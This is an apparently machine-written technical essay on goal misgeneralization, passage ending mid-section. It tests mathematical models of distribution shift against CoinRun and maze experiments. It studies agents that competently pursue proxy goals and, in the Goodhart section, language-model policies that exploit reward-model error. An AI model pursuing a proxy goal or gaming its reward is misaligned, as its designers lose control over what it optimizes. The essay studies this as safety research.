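# Which Mathematical Models of Distribution Shift Capture Goal Misgeneralization

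## What goal misgeneralization is and what a model of the shift must represent

Goal misgeneralization is a failure of machine learning in which a trained agent stays competent in conditions that differ from those in training but works towards a goal its designers did not intend. Researchers study it mostly in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The failure can happen even if every reward the agent received in training was correct.

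Two other failures can look like goal misgeneralization from outside. An agent can lose its skills in new conditions and stop pursuing any goal competently, which is usually called capability misgeneralization. Or the designers can write down the wrong reward, so that an agent that maximizes it still doesn't do what they wanted. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the wrong-reward case by score. An agent that exploits a badly written reward scores high on it, whereas an agent with a misgeneralized goal scores low on its training reward once conditions have changed. The paper also argues that lost skill is the milder problem, since an incompetent agent can only cause accidents, while a competent one with the wrong goal can steer its surroundings into arbitrarily bad states.

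Statistics has many mathematical models of changing conditions, most of them older than the study of goal misgeneralization. They describe noise in the inputs, changes in how often familiar cases occur, and changes in the rules linking one variable to another. Many were developed for prediction tasks, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a cat, and a predictor has no obvious goal to get wrong. We therefore need to check whether each model can represent a learned goal diverging from the intended one.

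### Levels, rewards and shifts

An environment is whatever the agent acts on. At each step it is in some state, the agent takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state, perhaps partly by chance. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions from what it observes. A reward function R assigns each step a numerical reward, and the return is the sum of these rewards over time, usually with later rewards discounted, as in r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … for some γ between 0 and 1. The aim of training is to find a policy with high expected return.

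Most experiments on goal misgeneralization use a large family of environments. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) calls each fully specified member of the family a level. For example, a level could be one maze with its walls, starting point and cheese in definite places. A probability distribution over levels determines how often the agent meets each one. A policy's regret in a level is the best return attainable there minus the return the policy gets.

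They also define the environment without any reward in it and add the reward function separately. This makes the subject tractable, because one can score the same walk through a maze with two different reward functions. The intended goal, written R, is the reward function the designers want the agent to pursue. A proxy goal, written R′, is another reward function for which the best behaviour is nearly the same as for R in training but different in some other situations. "Goal" here means a reward function and implies nothing about what goes on inside the network.

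A distribution shift is a difference between the situations an agent trained on and those in which people use it. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a difference between the probability distributions of the training and test environments. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) defines it more broadly, as any change in the probability distribution of a random variable. Neither definition mentions a goal, so both count a change in the colour of the walls and a change in the cheese's location as shifts, without identifying the cheese's location as the change that matters.

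### The coin at the end of the level

The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple platform video game. The character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right end, next to a wall. Langosco and colleagues trained a neural network on 100,000 such levels for 200 million time steps. They then tested it on levels where the coin was in a random reachable place.

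The agent ran to the right end of the level. It still handled the obstacles competently, and it generally went straight past the coin.

Any agent that runs right will bump into some coins on the way, so measuring how completely this one ignores the coin requires a baseline. Armstrong and colleagues repeated the experiment with 50,000 test levels. Their agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a program that picks at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down-right got it in 55.50%. They think it plausible that the 3.63-point difference comes from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. In one test level, the agent jumps against the right-hand wall over and over, with the coin in plain view behind it.

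Langosco and colleagues also trained a series of agents with the coin placed at random in varying shares of the training levels. With random placement in just 2% of levels, the agents went for the coin far more reliably at test, and larger shares helped further. The researchers counted it as a capability failure when an agent died or got stuck, and as goal misgeneralization when it reached the end of the level without the coin.

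I find the contrast between the 100,000 levels and the 2% the most instructive thing here, so it bears spelling out.

The 100,000 ordinary levels varied in their pits, platforms and enemies, and the agent learned to run and jump from that variety. But all of them had the coin at the right-hand end. A small number of other levels separated the two by placing the coin elsewhere.

The 2% figure is specific to this game, and the figure differs in other environments. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents in mazes using the common method of sampling levels from a fixed mix. When the cheese was usually in a corner, agents kept going to the corner until about 10% of the training levels had the cheese elsewhere. When the cheese was usually on a dish, agents needed only about 1% of levels with the cheese and dish apart to learn to go to the cheese.

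### Three definitions

Langosco and colleagues informally say that goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent gets low reward in the changed environment but continues to act capably and appears to optimize a different reward. "Capably" is the hard part, because every policy that fails at R does something instead, and the definition needs a test of whether that behavior is goal-directed.

They take their test from Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*. An observer can describe any system as a device, which maps inputs to outputs by a fixed rule, or as an agent, which acts so as to achieve something. To compare the two descriptions, the observer lists possible rules d and possible goals R, gives each a prior weight w, and works out how probable the observed path τ is under each list:

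P(τ | agent) = the sum over all R of w(R) · P(τ | R)

P(τ | device) = the sum over all d of w(d) · P(τ | d)

P(τ | R) is the probability that an agent pursuing R, with some allowance for mistakes, would take the path τ, and P(τ | d) is the probability that the rule d would produce it. Langosco and colleagues formally define a policy as undergoing goal misgeneralization if, after the shift, its reward is low and P(τ | agent) exceeds P(τ | device) on average over the paths it takes.

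Langosco and colleagues tried this on paths they constructed in a 20-by-20 grid. A path to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of being an agent's, as did a path to its new location. For the wandering path of a policy that had memorized only one route, the probability was 0.0674. The paths were designed to fit their categories, so the results show that the test can sort clear cases. They do not extend to CoinRun, where the calculation would be far harder. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior over goals is hard to define and that the sums quickly become intractable in large environments.

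The verdict also depends on the observer's priors, as Orseau and colleagues stress. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. Another of their test cases is a system that turns whenever it meets a wall. The device description fits it much better than the agent description (a negative log-likelihood of 20.09 against 45.55, where lower is better), even though the system may seem to want to avoid walls. This somewhat weakens the case for calling the CoinRun network an agent, because "run right, and jump when something is in the way" is similar to a wall-follower's rule. A program that presses buttons at random also collects nearly as many coins as the trained network, so the case has to depend on how well the network deals with monsters and pits.

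Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, do not use the comparison, and they add the condition that the agent must still be capable of the intended goal after the shift. Its behaviour after the shift must also be consistent with some other goal and inconsistent with the intended one. They count an agent as capable of a task if a little tuning would make it perform the task well.

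Because of the added condition, the two definitions disagree in some cases. Suppose a fault in a mouse's sensors makes cheese invisible to it after the shift, and the mouse walks briskly to the corner where cheese used to be. Its reward is low and its path looks like an agent's, so it meets the definition of Langosco and colleagues. But light tuning cannot get it to cheese it cannot detect, so it does not meet the definition of Shah and colleagues, which covers only agents that could have done the right thing.

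The 2023 definition, by Armstrong and colleagues, uses two sets of environments: E for training and E′ for testing. Write best(R) for a policy that maximizes expected reward under R. An agent with policy π undergoes goal misgeneralization if there is a reward function R′ such that

π ≈ best(R′) ≈ best(R) on E, and

π ≈ best(R′) ≉ best(R) on E′.

This puts the training side into the formula, where the formal condition of Langosco and colleagues concerns only what happens after the shift. It is also the easiest of the three to carry over to other models of shift, since one can replace E and E′ with whatever a given model uses for "before" and "after". (Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, do this with interventions on a causal model.)

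Taken literally, though, the formula covers too many cases. Rewards here can depend on the action, so for any deterministic policy there is a reward function R′ that gives 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for everything else, which makes the policy best for R′ everywhere. An agent that behaves well in training and spins on the spot afterwards would therefore satisfy both lines, although it has plainly just broken down. The formula also compares policies and not scores, so an agent that reaches the coin by an unusual route might count as different from best(R) even if it scores just as well. Limiting R′ to goals an observer would find plausible and requiring a low return on R fixes both problems. The prior weights and the low-reward condition of Langosco and colleagues do this, but somebody has to choose the weights.

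### Many goals fit the same behaviour

All three definitions rely on some other goal that fits the agent's behaviour, and usually more than one does. An agent that runs to the end of a CoinRun level could be trying to reach the right-hand end, to reach the tall wall there, or simply to move right. Researchers who try to infer goals from behaviour have long had this problem. More data of the same kind does not solve it, because the agent would act the same way in all of those situations under any of the candidate goals.

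Langosco and colleagues reply that they do not need a unique answer, because a plausible proxy goal is enough to show that the agent is competently doing the wrong thing. They also ran an experiment to choose between two of the candidate goals, in which they made the wall at the end of the level permeable. An agent whose goal was to reach the wall should stop there or come back to it. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

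The training method in the same experiment uses two components, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates how good each situation is. The critic gave its highest values to situations just left of the wall, where the coin had always been, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference to its estimates. So the actor's behaviour fits "move right" while the critic's estimates fit "get to the wall", and neither fits "get the coin".

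Shah and colleagues accept that behaviour can be consistent with several goals at once, and their definition requires only that the intended goal is not among them. This seems the better answer, because the intended goal is the one thing the designers can supply. A second maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues illustrates the ambiguity. They trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line and then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Whether that is a failure depends on whether the designers cared about yellow things or about lines, and the training data are consistent with both.

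A single network does not always behave as if it had one goal. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network that Langosco's team had trained with cheese always in the top right region of the maze. In about 5,000 mazes with a fork where the network had to choose between the cheese and the corner, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. Three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the fork, predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The network was more likely to go to the cheese when it was close by. "Go to the corner" therefore describes, at best, what the network does in some mazes.

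The evidence so far suggests that goals remain a useful way to describe agents outside training. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, then offered them 276 different pairs of objects, including colours and shapes the agents had never seen. For each agent, they gave every object a single score and predicted that the agent would choose the higher-scoring object more often. On pairs not used to fit the scores, the prediction was right 89.73% of the time. Nothing in training forced the agents to be that consistent. A reward function can therefore fairly describe what such an agent does after a shift, provided it ranks many things rather than specifying a single target.

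### What has to be in place

Langosco and colleagues name two prerequisites for goal misgeneralization. First, the training environment must be diverse enough for the agent to learn robust skills. Otherwise the agent tends to memorize sequences of actions, which stop working after a shift. Second, some proxy goal must correlate with the intended goal in training but not after the shift. Without such a proxy, an agent that did well in training would do badly later only if it stopped acting competently.

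The correlation in training need not be perfect. In another of their mazes, the agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each opening uses up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so an agent that collected every key did well. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect keys it had no use for.

Langosco and colleagues point out that both prerequisites are easily met, since nearly every realistic task needs varied training and complex environments contain many proxies. The prerequisites are necessary but not sufficient, and they don't explain why training leads to the proxy in one case and the intended goal in another.

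### A maze with fixed numbers

We can compare models of shift on a small example adapted from the corner maze of Abdel Sadek and colleagues. A mouse moves through a maze with one piece of cheese. The intended goal R gives a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, and the proxy goal R′ gives a reward of 1 for reaching the top left corner. The cheese is away from the corner in 1% of levels during training and 90% afterward. Levels with the cheese away from the corner are distinguishing levels, meaning that a policy that is best for the proxy goal does badly on them under the intended goal.

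For simplicity, assume there is no discounting and that a mouse heading for one target never crosses the other by accident. (The CoinRun baseline's 55.50% shows how much accidental success can obscure which target a policy pursues.) Consider three policies: the cheese policy always reaches the cheese, the corner policy always reaches the corner, and the stuck policy walks to the corner if the cheese is there and otherwise stands still.

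| Policy | Return on R, training | Return on R, later | Return on R′, training | Return on R′, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| Corner | 0.99 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stuck | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.10 |

The corner policy earns 1 in each ordinary level and 0 in each distinguishing level, so it averages 0.99 in training and 0.10 afterwards. Its average regret rises from 0.01 to 0.90. The loss is easy to miss in training, because someone who watches the mouse in 100 randomly chosen training levels has about a 37% chance (0.99 to the power of 100) of never seeing it fail. A 1% share of distinguishing levels in training is realistic, and it is well under the roughly 10% at which agents in the original corner maze began to go for the cheese.

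The awkward comparison is between the corner policy and the stuck policy. By the intended goal they have identical scores, before and after. One of them has misgeneralized its goal and the other has lost its competence, and no amount of staring at the return on R will reveal which is which. The difference appears only in the columns for R′, where the corner policy keeps its perfect score and the stuck policy collapses. (The stuck policy is also the kind of case that slips through the formula of Armstrong and colleagues, with an R′ that pays for standing still whenever the cheese is away from the corner.)

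### Five requirements

A mathematical model of the shift captures goal misgeneralization to the extent that it meets the following requirements.

1. It lets two goals agree in training and diverge later. The model needs room for two reward functions over the same situations, and it must allow near-agreement as well as perfect agreement, since the cheese and the corner already differ in one training level out of a hundred.

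2. It lets competence survive. A model in which every shift degrades the agent's behaviour can describe the stuck policy and nothing else. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, give a reason to keep the two apart. Imagine an agent that plans with one learned component that predicts the effects of its actions and another that predicts reward. Better prediction of effects should reduce failures of capability. If the reward component is biased, the same improvement can make goal misgeneralization worse, because the agent now plans more competently towards the wrong thing.

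3. It identifies the situations in which the goals diverge. In the maze these are the levels with the cheese away from the corner. A single number for the size of the shift is not enough. The share of distinguishing levels rises by 0.89, but a repainting of the walls in 89% of the levels would be just as large a change in probability, and both mice could ignore it.

4. It covers changes that originate in the agent. The maze example changes the world and leaves the mouse alone, which is convenient but not general. Langosco and colleagues observe that when an agent learns from its own experience, each update of the policy already shifts the distribution it trains on. A mouse that learns to squeeze through gaps will also find itself in places no earlier mouse reached, in mazes that nobody has altered.

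5. People can apply it without already knowing the proxy goal. In CoinRun, "move right" was a hypothesis about an agent that had already learned something, and it took a permeable wall to separate it from "move to the wall". Designers who could name the proxy beforehand could put the missing levels into training and be done. Abdel Sadek and colleagues accordingly assume no prior knowledge of the proxy goal or of the distinguishing levels, although they do assume that designers can train on such levels once they have found them, with a reliable reward there.

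The third and fifth requirements are in tension. To mark the levels where two goals differ, the designers would normally want to know both goals, but they know only R. They can still measure how far a policy falls short under R in any level they can construct.

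## Shift as additive noise

The simplest mathematical model of a shift adds a random quantity e to a quantity x that had a definite value in training, giving x′ = x + e. The noise e usually averages zero, and its variance (the average of its square) measures how large it tends to be. Some versions instead put a hard bound on e and use the worst value within that bound.

What the model can represent depends on what x is. It can be an observation, as when a camera adds grain to its picture of a maze. It can be the state of the world, as when someone nudges the cheese. It can be the dynamics, the rule by which one state leads to the next, as when the mouse's paws slip. Or it can be an estimate of the reward. The equation is the same each time, but the consequences for goals are very different. (In causal terms, as Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, note,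 adding noise to a variable is a random mixture of interventions that each move it by a fixed amount.)

### Noise in the maze

The first case adds noise to the observed position of the cheese but doesn't move the real cheese, which is usually in the corner. If the error is too small to send the mouse to the wrong square, the cheese policy still earns 1.00 and the corner policy still earns 0.99, as in training.

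Suppose larger sensor errors cause the cheese policy to fail in a share q of levels, so that its return falls to 1 − q. The corner policy's return stays at 0.99 because it never uses the cheese's position. Once q passes 1%, the corner policy has the higher return under the intended goal, and training with such a sensor would favour the proxy.

Noise in the dynamics doesn't separate the policies either. A mouse whose paws slip moves more slowly, whether it is heading for the cheese or the corner.

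Noise in the real cheese's position gives the corner policy and the cheese policy different expected returns. If a level has the cheese in the corner and noise moves it elsewhere with probability p, the corner policy's expected return drops from 1 to 1 − p, while the cheese policy's stays at 1. Over the whole training mix, the corner policy's expected return is 0.99(1 − p), which equals its return after the shift, 0.10, when p ≈ 0.90. The noise model can therefore represent the shift in the maze, provided the noise acts on this one variable and moves the cheese far enough.

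The size of a shift matters because a small one may leave the proxy nearly as good as before. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the cheese placed randomly within a region at the corner of the maze, and varied the region's size from 1 to 16. Larger regions improved behaviour in fully randomized mazes, but the agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

The frequency of distinguishing levels in training also matters. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a theorem about training that stops within some margin ε of the best average return. If distinguishing levels make up at most a share ε of training, some policy within that margin is optimal for the proxy goal after the shift but does badly on the intended goal. With noise on the cheese, the share of distinguishing levels is 0.01 + 0.99p, so for ε = 0.05 the corner policy remains acceptable up to p of about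 4%. The theorem shows only that such a policy exists, not that training will find it.

### What the model is good for

Additive noise is a reasonable description of cheap sensors and grainy images, and it comes with real guarantees.

Linear regression predicts a target as a weighted sum of inputs. *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2018) considers the case where an independent measurement error with variance up to γ is added to each input. The worst-case expected squared error is then the ordinary error plus γ times the sum of the squared weights. This extra term is the ridge penalty, a standard device for keeping weights small. A model fitted to withstand this kind of noise therefore avoids relying too heavily on any single input.

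Classifiers have a counterpart called randomized smoothing. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise to an input many times and returns the most common answer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* gives the distance within which no change to the input can alter that answer: the 2019 paper proves a radius of

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the most common and second most common answers, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the Gaussian cumulative distribution. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is about 0.64. The result is tight, in that nobody can certify a larger radius from those probabilities alone.

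Such a certificate shows that the output stays constant, which is not evidence that the agent has the right goal. For example, a mouse that ignores the cheese is perfectly robust to every perturbation of the cheese's position.

Artificial noise is an inconsistent substitute for natural shifts, even when only a model's competence is at issue. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) compared artificial corruptions of images with natural changes of dataset. No single corruption correlated highly with all the natural shifts, and models trained on the better-correlated ones, such as blur and brightness, gained no significant robustness to the dataset changes. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) found that some selections of corruptions were much more predictive than others.

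### Anchor regression

In the clearest theory of bounded additive shifts, the shift propagates through a causal system, so changing one variable also changes the variables that depend on it. The theory requires training data from several environments, such as different hospitals. The variable that records the environment is called the anchor.

For each environment e, let w_e be its share of the data, μ_e(b) the average prediction error there, and σ_e²(b) the variance of the error around that average. Anchor regression picks the weights b that minimize

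Σ w_e σ_e²(b) + γ Σ w_e μ_e(b)².

At γ = 1 this is ordinary least squares. A larger γ puts a heavier penalty on errors that differ systematically across environments.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that this quantity equals the worst expected squared error over a definite set of shifts. If A is the anchor and the matrix M describes how it pushes on the other variables, the set contains every shift v with

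vvᵀ ≼ γ M E[AAᵀ] Mᵀ,

where ≼ means that the right side minus the left has no negative eigenvalue. In words, the method protects against shifts in the directions in which the training environments already differed, up to √γ times their typical size there. The theorem assumes that the system is linear.

Their worked example has a hidden variable H that influences both the input and the target. In training, X = A + H + noise and Y = X + 2H + noise, where A is +1 or −1 with equal probability and all the other random terms have variance 1. The causal effect of X on Y is 1. But X also carries information about H, so least squares settles on a weight of about 1.66. Now replace A with a fixed push t. For any weight b the expected squared error works out as (1 − b)²(t² + 1) + (3 − b)² + 1, which gives:

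| Method | Weight | Error at t = 0 | Error at t = 1.8 | Error at t = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 6.24 | 28.00 |
| Least squares (γ = 1) | 1.67 | 3.22 | 4.66 | 14.33 |
| Anchor regression (γ = 5) | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.28 | 6.06 |
| Causal weight (γ → ∞) | 1.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

Least squares gains accuracy from a correlation that holds in training, but loses accuracy when X shifts on its own. This is the closest thing in the noise literature to a learned proxy. The causal weight's error stays the same under any shift in X, but it is less accurate than least squares when the shift is small. It also protects only against shifts in X. In a second example, the shift acts on the hidden variable instead, and the causal weight does worse than least squares at every shift size.

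*Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025) applies the method to hospital data, where it guards against new hospitals that differ in the same ways the training hospitals differ from one another, but to a greater degree.

Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025) show in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* that training data determine the causal weights only along directions in which the training environments shifted. If a new shift has a component of squared size γ′ in any other direction, the worst-case error grows linearly in γ′ for every method. When the shift is entirely in new directions, the errors of anchor regression and least squares grow at the same rate. For large shifts in new directions, the best available predictor does not use those directions.

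In the maze, if the cheese is in the corner in every training level, the direction "cheese away from corner" is missing from the data, and no value of γ can add it. If the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of levels, at a displacement of +k or −k along some line, the data include that direction, but the average squared displacement is only 0.01k², so covering a displacement of k requires γ = 100. That also multiplies the tolerated size of every other shift by ten, which reduces accuracy on ordinary levels.

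*CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts* (Londschien, 2026) addresses this problem. In one example, 90% of the data come from environments shifted by 1 in one direction and 10% from environments shifted by 3 in another. Ordinary anchor regression needs γ of at least 10 to cover the rare environments. Londschien averages the squared mean errors over the worst fraction α of environments instead of over all of them, and with α = 0.1, γ = 1 is enough. In the maze, α = 0.01 would have the same effect.

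I think this is a real improvement, and it doesn't require anyone to name the proxy. But someone still has to group the training levels so that the rare ones stand out. The theory is also about a predictor, which has no skills that could stay intact while its goal misgeneralizes.

### Two features that agree in training

Suppose that two features are identical in training, each with variance 1: say, how far to the left the cheese is and how far to the left the corner is, as seen from the mouse's varying starting points. Add independent noise of variance t to each. Their covariance is still 1, but each variance is now 1 + t, so their correlation falls to

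1/(1 + t).

At t = 0.25 it is 0.8, and at t = 1 it is 0.5. So noise does pull the two apart.

If the noise is added to everything, though, it also affects the walls. The best linear estimate of a wall's true position from one noisy reading (again with variance 1 before the noise) has an expected squared error of t/(1 + t), which is 0.2 at t = 0.25 and 0.5 at t = 1. This error and the correlation between cheese and corner add up to 1, so noise that lowers the correlation raises the error by the same amount, and the mouse needs to know where the walls are to navigate competently.

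The noise also does not favour the intended feature. A linear predictor trained to recover the two features' common value from their noisy versions gives each the same weight, 1/(2 + t), because averaging two noisy readings gives a more accurate estimate than using one. When the cheese later moves away from the corner, this predictor points halfway between them.

If noise is added only to the cheese's real position, a variance of 3 lowers the correlation to 0.5 and the walls get no noise. If the maze has a thousand variables and the noise is spread evenly across them, it takes a total variance of 1,000 to get the same correlation.

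There is a general result behind this contrast. For linear classifiers with d inputs, *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves that random noise has to be larger than the best-aimed perturbation by a factor of about √d to change the answer. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 inputs, so the factor is around 111. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) extends the analysis to nonlinear classifiers and to perturbations confined to a random subspace. (With discrete inputs, the analogous comparison is between random bit flips and a single well-chosen cue.)

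Adding noise separates the goals efficiently only when the noise is applied to the variable on which they differ. The separation then comes from the choice of variable rather than the Gaussian form of the noise, so placing the cheese at one of two positions with equal probability would work just as well.

### Would large or heavy-tailed noise be enough?

Raising the variance of the noise on everything runs into the trade-off above, even if enough noise would eventually move the cheese without being aimed at it. At t = 9, the correlation is down to 0.1, but the wall readings are nine-tenths noise.

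Heavy-tailed noise is a better model than Gaussian noise. A heavy-tailed distribution produces extreme values much more often than a Gaussian does, and when a sum of heavy-tailed terms is large, one extreme term is usually responsible. Noise like this barely changes most variables but occasionally changes one by a large amount, and sometimes that variable will be the cheese's position.

Suppose the maze has 51 movable things, the cheese and 50 others, and each jumps independently with probability q. The cheese then jumps alone in a share q(1 − q)⁵⁰ of levels, which peaks at 0.73% when q = 1/51. The shift in the maze raises the share of distinguishing levels from 1% to 90%, and no value of q comes close to 90% while leaving everything else in place.

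The defender can reply that the other 50 things needn't stay in place. If the mouse can run scrambled mazes as well as ordinary ones, the defender can set q to 0.9 and scramble everything. The goals then lead to different behavior, and the mouse remains competent. This seems right to me, and it is roughly what happens when designers randomize a whole simulator. But it works only if the noise acts on a list of objects in which the cheese has its own entry. Noise on pixels never moves the real cheese, however heavy the noise's tails. Somebody has to choose the list, and choosing one that includes the cheese is a weaker form of aiming the shift at it.

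### Error in the reward

Additive noise has a separate and more common use in the theory of imperfect rewards. Designers want to maximize a true value V but can only measure U = V + X, where X is error. Selecting strongly for U selects partly for X. This effect is usually called regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Suppose V and an independent error are Gaussian with variances a and b, and U is their sum. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) shows that if a is larger than b, V averages about a/(a + b) times m among cases where U exceeds a high threshold m. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, that average is 0.8m. U therefore overstates V in these cases, but V still rises with U on average.

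This can fail when the error is heavy-tailed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies language models trained on a learned reward with a penalty on their KL divergence from the original model, which measures how much the two models' output distributions differ. It proves that with heavy-tailed error, some policies get arbitrarily high measured reward with almost no KL divergence, while being no more useful than the original.

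When the error is heavy-tailed, making extreme errors slightly more common can raise the average reward with little increase in KL divergence. For example, if the tail falls like 1/x², the original model might produce an error above 1,000 with probability one in a million. Raising that probability to 1% adds at least about 10 to the average reward and increases KL divergence by roughly 0.08 units. If the tail fell exponentially, raising the probability to 1% would increase KL divergence by about 10 units. When V and the error are independent and both light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, V grows without bound as the KL penalty weakens.

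Whether the error is independent of V matters as much as how heavy the tails are. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which V is a standard Gaussian and the error has variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every value of V, yet selecting for increasingly high U drives the average of V back to zero, because only cases with V between −1 and 1 have errors that can raise them above the selection threshold. Majka and El-Mhamdi give a dependent, heavy-tailed example in which V falls to its minimum, and falls faster when the tail is lighter.

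In practice the tails look fairly light. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 texts from a language model with the reward model Starling 7B-alpha and found that the scores were approximately normally distributed. They also searched for high-scoring token sequences. Using the best one 1% of the time would require 13.35 units of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. They think real errors are probably not independent of V, which may be why other researchers have seen usefulness decline under heavy optimization despite the light tails.

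According to *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026), choosing the highest-scoring of n candidate answers avoids the severe form of catastrophic Goodhart for a broad class of heavy tails. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) derives an exact formula for the loss of true reward under a KL penalty of strength λ. If the measured reward overrates an answer by N, the answer's relative weight is multiplied by e^(N/λ). For N = 1, this factor is about 2.7 at λ = 1 and about 22,000 at λ = 0.1. Averaging many reward models removes their independent errors but not any bias they share.

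The fault here lies in the feedback rather than in a shift in the world, since the situations can be the same before and after.

Reward noise can still contribute to goal misgeneralization. The cheese policy earns on average only 0.01 more reward per training level than the corner policy. If each recorded reward carries independent noise of variance 1, that difference reaches twice its standard error only after about 80,000 levels per policy. With fewer levels, the feedback from the 1% of levels that distinguish the policies is hard to detect.

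One can also write any proxy goal as R′ = R + X by defining X as the difference. In the maze, X is zero when the mouse reaches cheese in the corner, +1 when it reaches an empty corner, and −1 when it reaches cheese anywhere else. The location of the cheese completely determines this error, which is zero in 99% of training levels, so it is nothing like independent noise.

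## Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

The distribution of the cheese's location in the maze changes between training and use. Statistics has a standard scheme for such changes that doesn't involve noise. It was developed for prediction, where a program sees an input x (called a covariate in older terminology) and must give the correct output y, the label. For a spam filter, x is an email and y is "spam" or "not spam".

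The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of each pair of input and label. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, start from the two equivalent ways to factorize it:

P(x, y) = P(y | x) · P(x)

P(x, y) = P(x | y) · P(y)

P(x) is how common each input is, and P(y) is how common each label is. P(y | x) is the probability of a label given the input, and P(x | y) is the probability of an input given the label. Each type of shift changes some of these distributions and keeps another fixed.

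| Shift | What changes | What stays fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(x) | P(y given x) | A new user gets more newsletters but agrees with earlier users on which are spam |
| Label shift | P(y) | P(x given y) | More patients have flu, and flu still causes the same symptoms |
| Concept shift | P(y given x) and P(x given y) | Neither conditional; P(x) may stay the same | A user comes to regard a familiar newsletter as spam |

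Covariate shift and label shift can overlap. If no input can occur with both labels, changing only how often each label occurs satisfies both definitions. González and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by requiring P(x | y) to change in a covariate shift.

### The moved cheese as a covariate shift

In the maze, let x be a whole level as the mouse observes it, and let y be the best course of action in that level under the intended goal R. The share of levels with the cheese away from the corner rises from 1% to 90%, so P(x) changes. The best course of action in any level is still to go to the cheese, so P(y | x) stays the same.

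This holds for more than mazes. In the formal setting of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, the policy observes which level it is in, so a single policy can act optimally in every level, and the best action in a level doesn't depend on how often that level occurs. With a fully observed state and a fixed R, a new mix of levels can therefore change only P(x), as long as a fixed rule breaks ties between equally good actions. A level includes its own rules of movement, so a maze with slippery floors is another x, and changing the physics also changes only P(x).

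So goal misgeneralization under these conditions is always a covariate shift. The proxy goal gives each level a second label, "go to the corner", which matches the intended label y in 99% of training levels and 10% of later ones. But P(x, y) includes only y, so anyone who wants to discuss the proxy has to add it to the model.

### Why label shift fits badly

The maze can also look like a label shift. If the only labels are "corner" and "elsewhere", the frequency of "corner" falls from 0.99 to 0.10, and the levels that go with each label can look the same as before. González and colleagues point out this overlap.

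Label shift no longer describes the change once the labels are moves the mouse can make. Suppose the best first move is equally often left or up when the cheese is in the top left corner, and equally often each of the four directions when it is elsewhere. Among training levels where "left" is correct, only 0.5% have the cheese away from the corner (0.0025 out of 0.4975). After the shift, 82% do (0.225 out of 0.275). Label shift requires the distribution of inputs for each label to stay the same, but the distribution for "left" has changed greatly.

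González and colleagues describe a similar effect in ecology. Researchers who count plankton often group many species into a few broad classes. A class can grow because one of its species has multiplied, which also changes how the class looks overall. If the researchers had labelled each species separately, this would have been an ordinary label shift. Splitting "left" into "left, towards cheese in the corner" and "left, towards cheese elsewhere" would likewise make label shift apply to the maze, but only someone who already suspected that the corner mattered would think to do this.

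### Concept shift: a new goal or a hidden variable

In a fully observed maze, a true concept shift would require the best action in the same level to change. This happens if the designers change the intended goal, say from cheese to water. A mouse that still goes to the cheese is then pursuing the goal it was trained for. González and colleagues note that no learner can be robust to arbitrary changes of this kind, and that a learner needs new labelled examples to adapt. In goal misgeneralization, by contrast, the training rewards remain correct because the intended goal hasn't changed.

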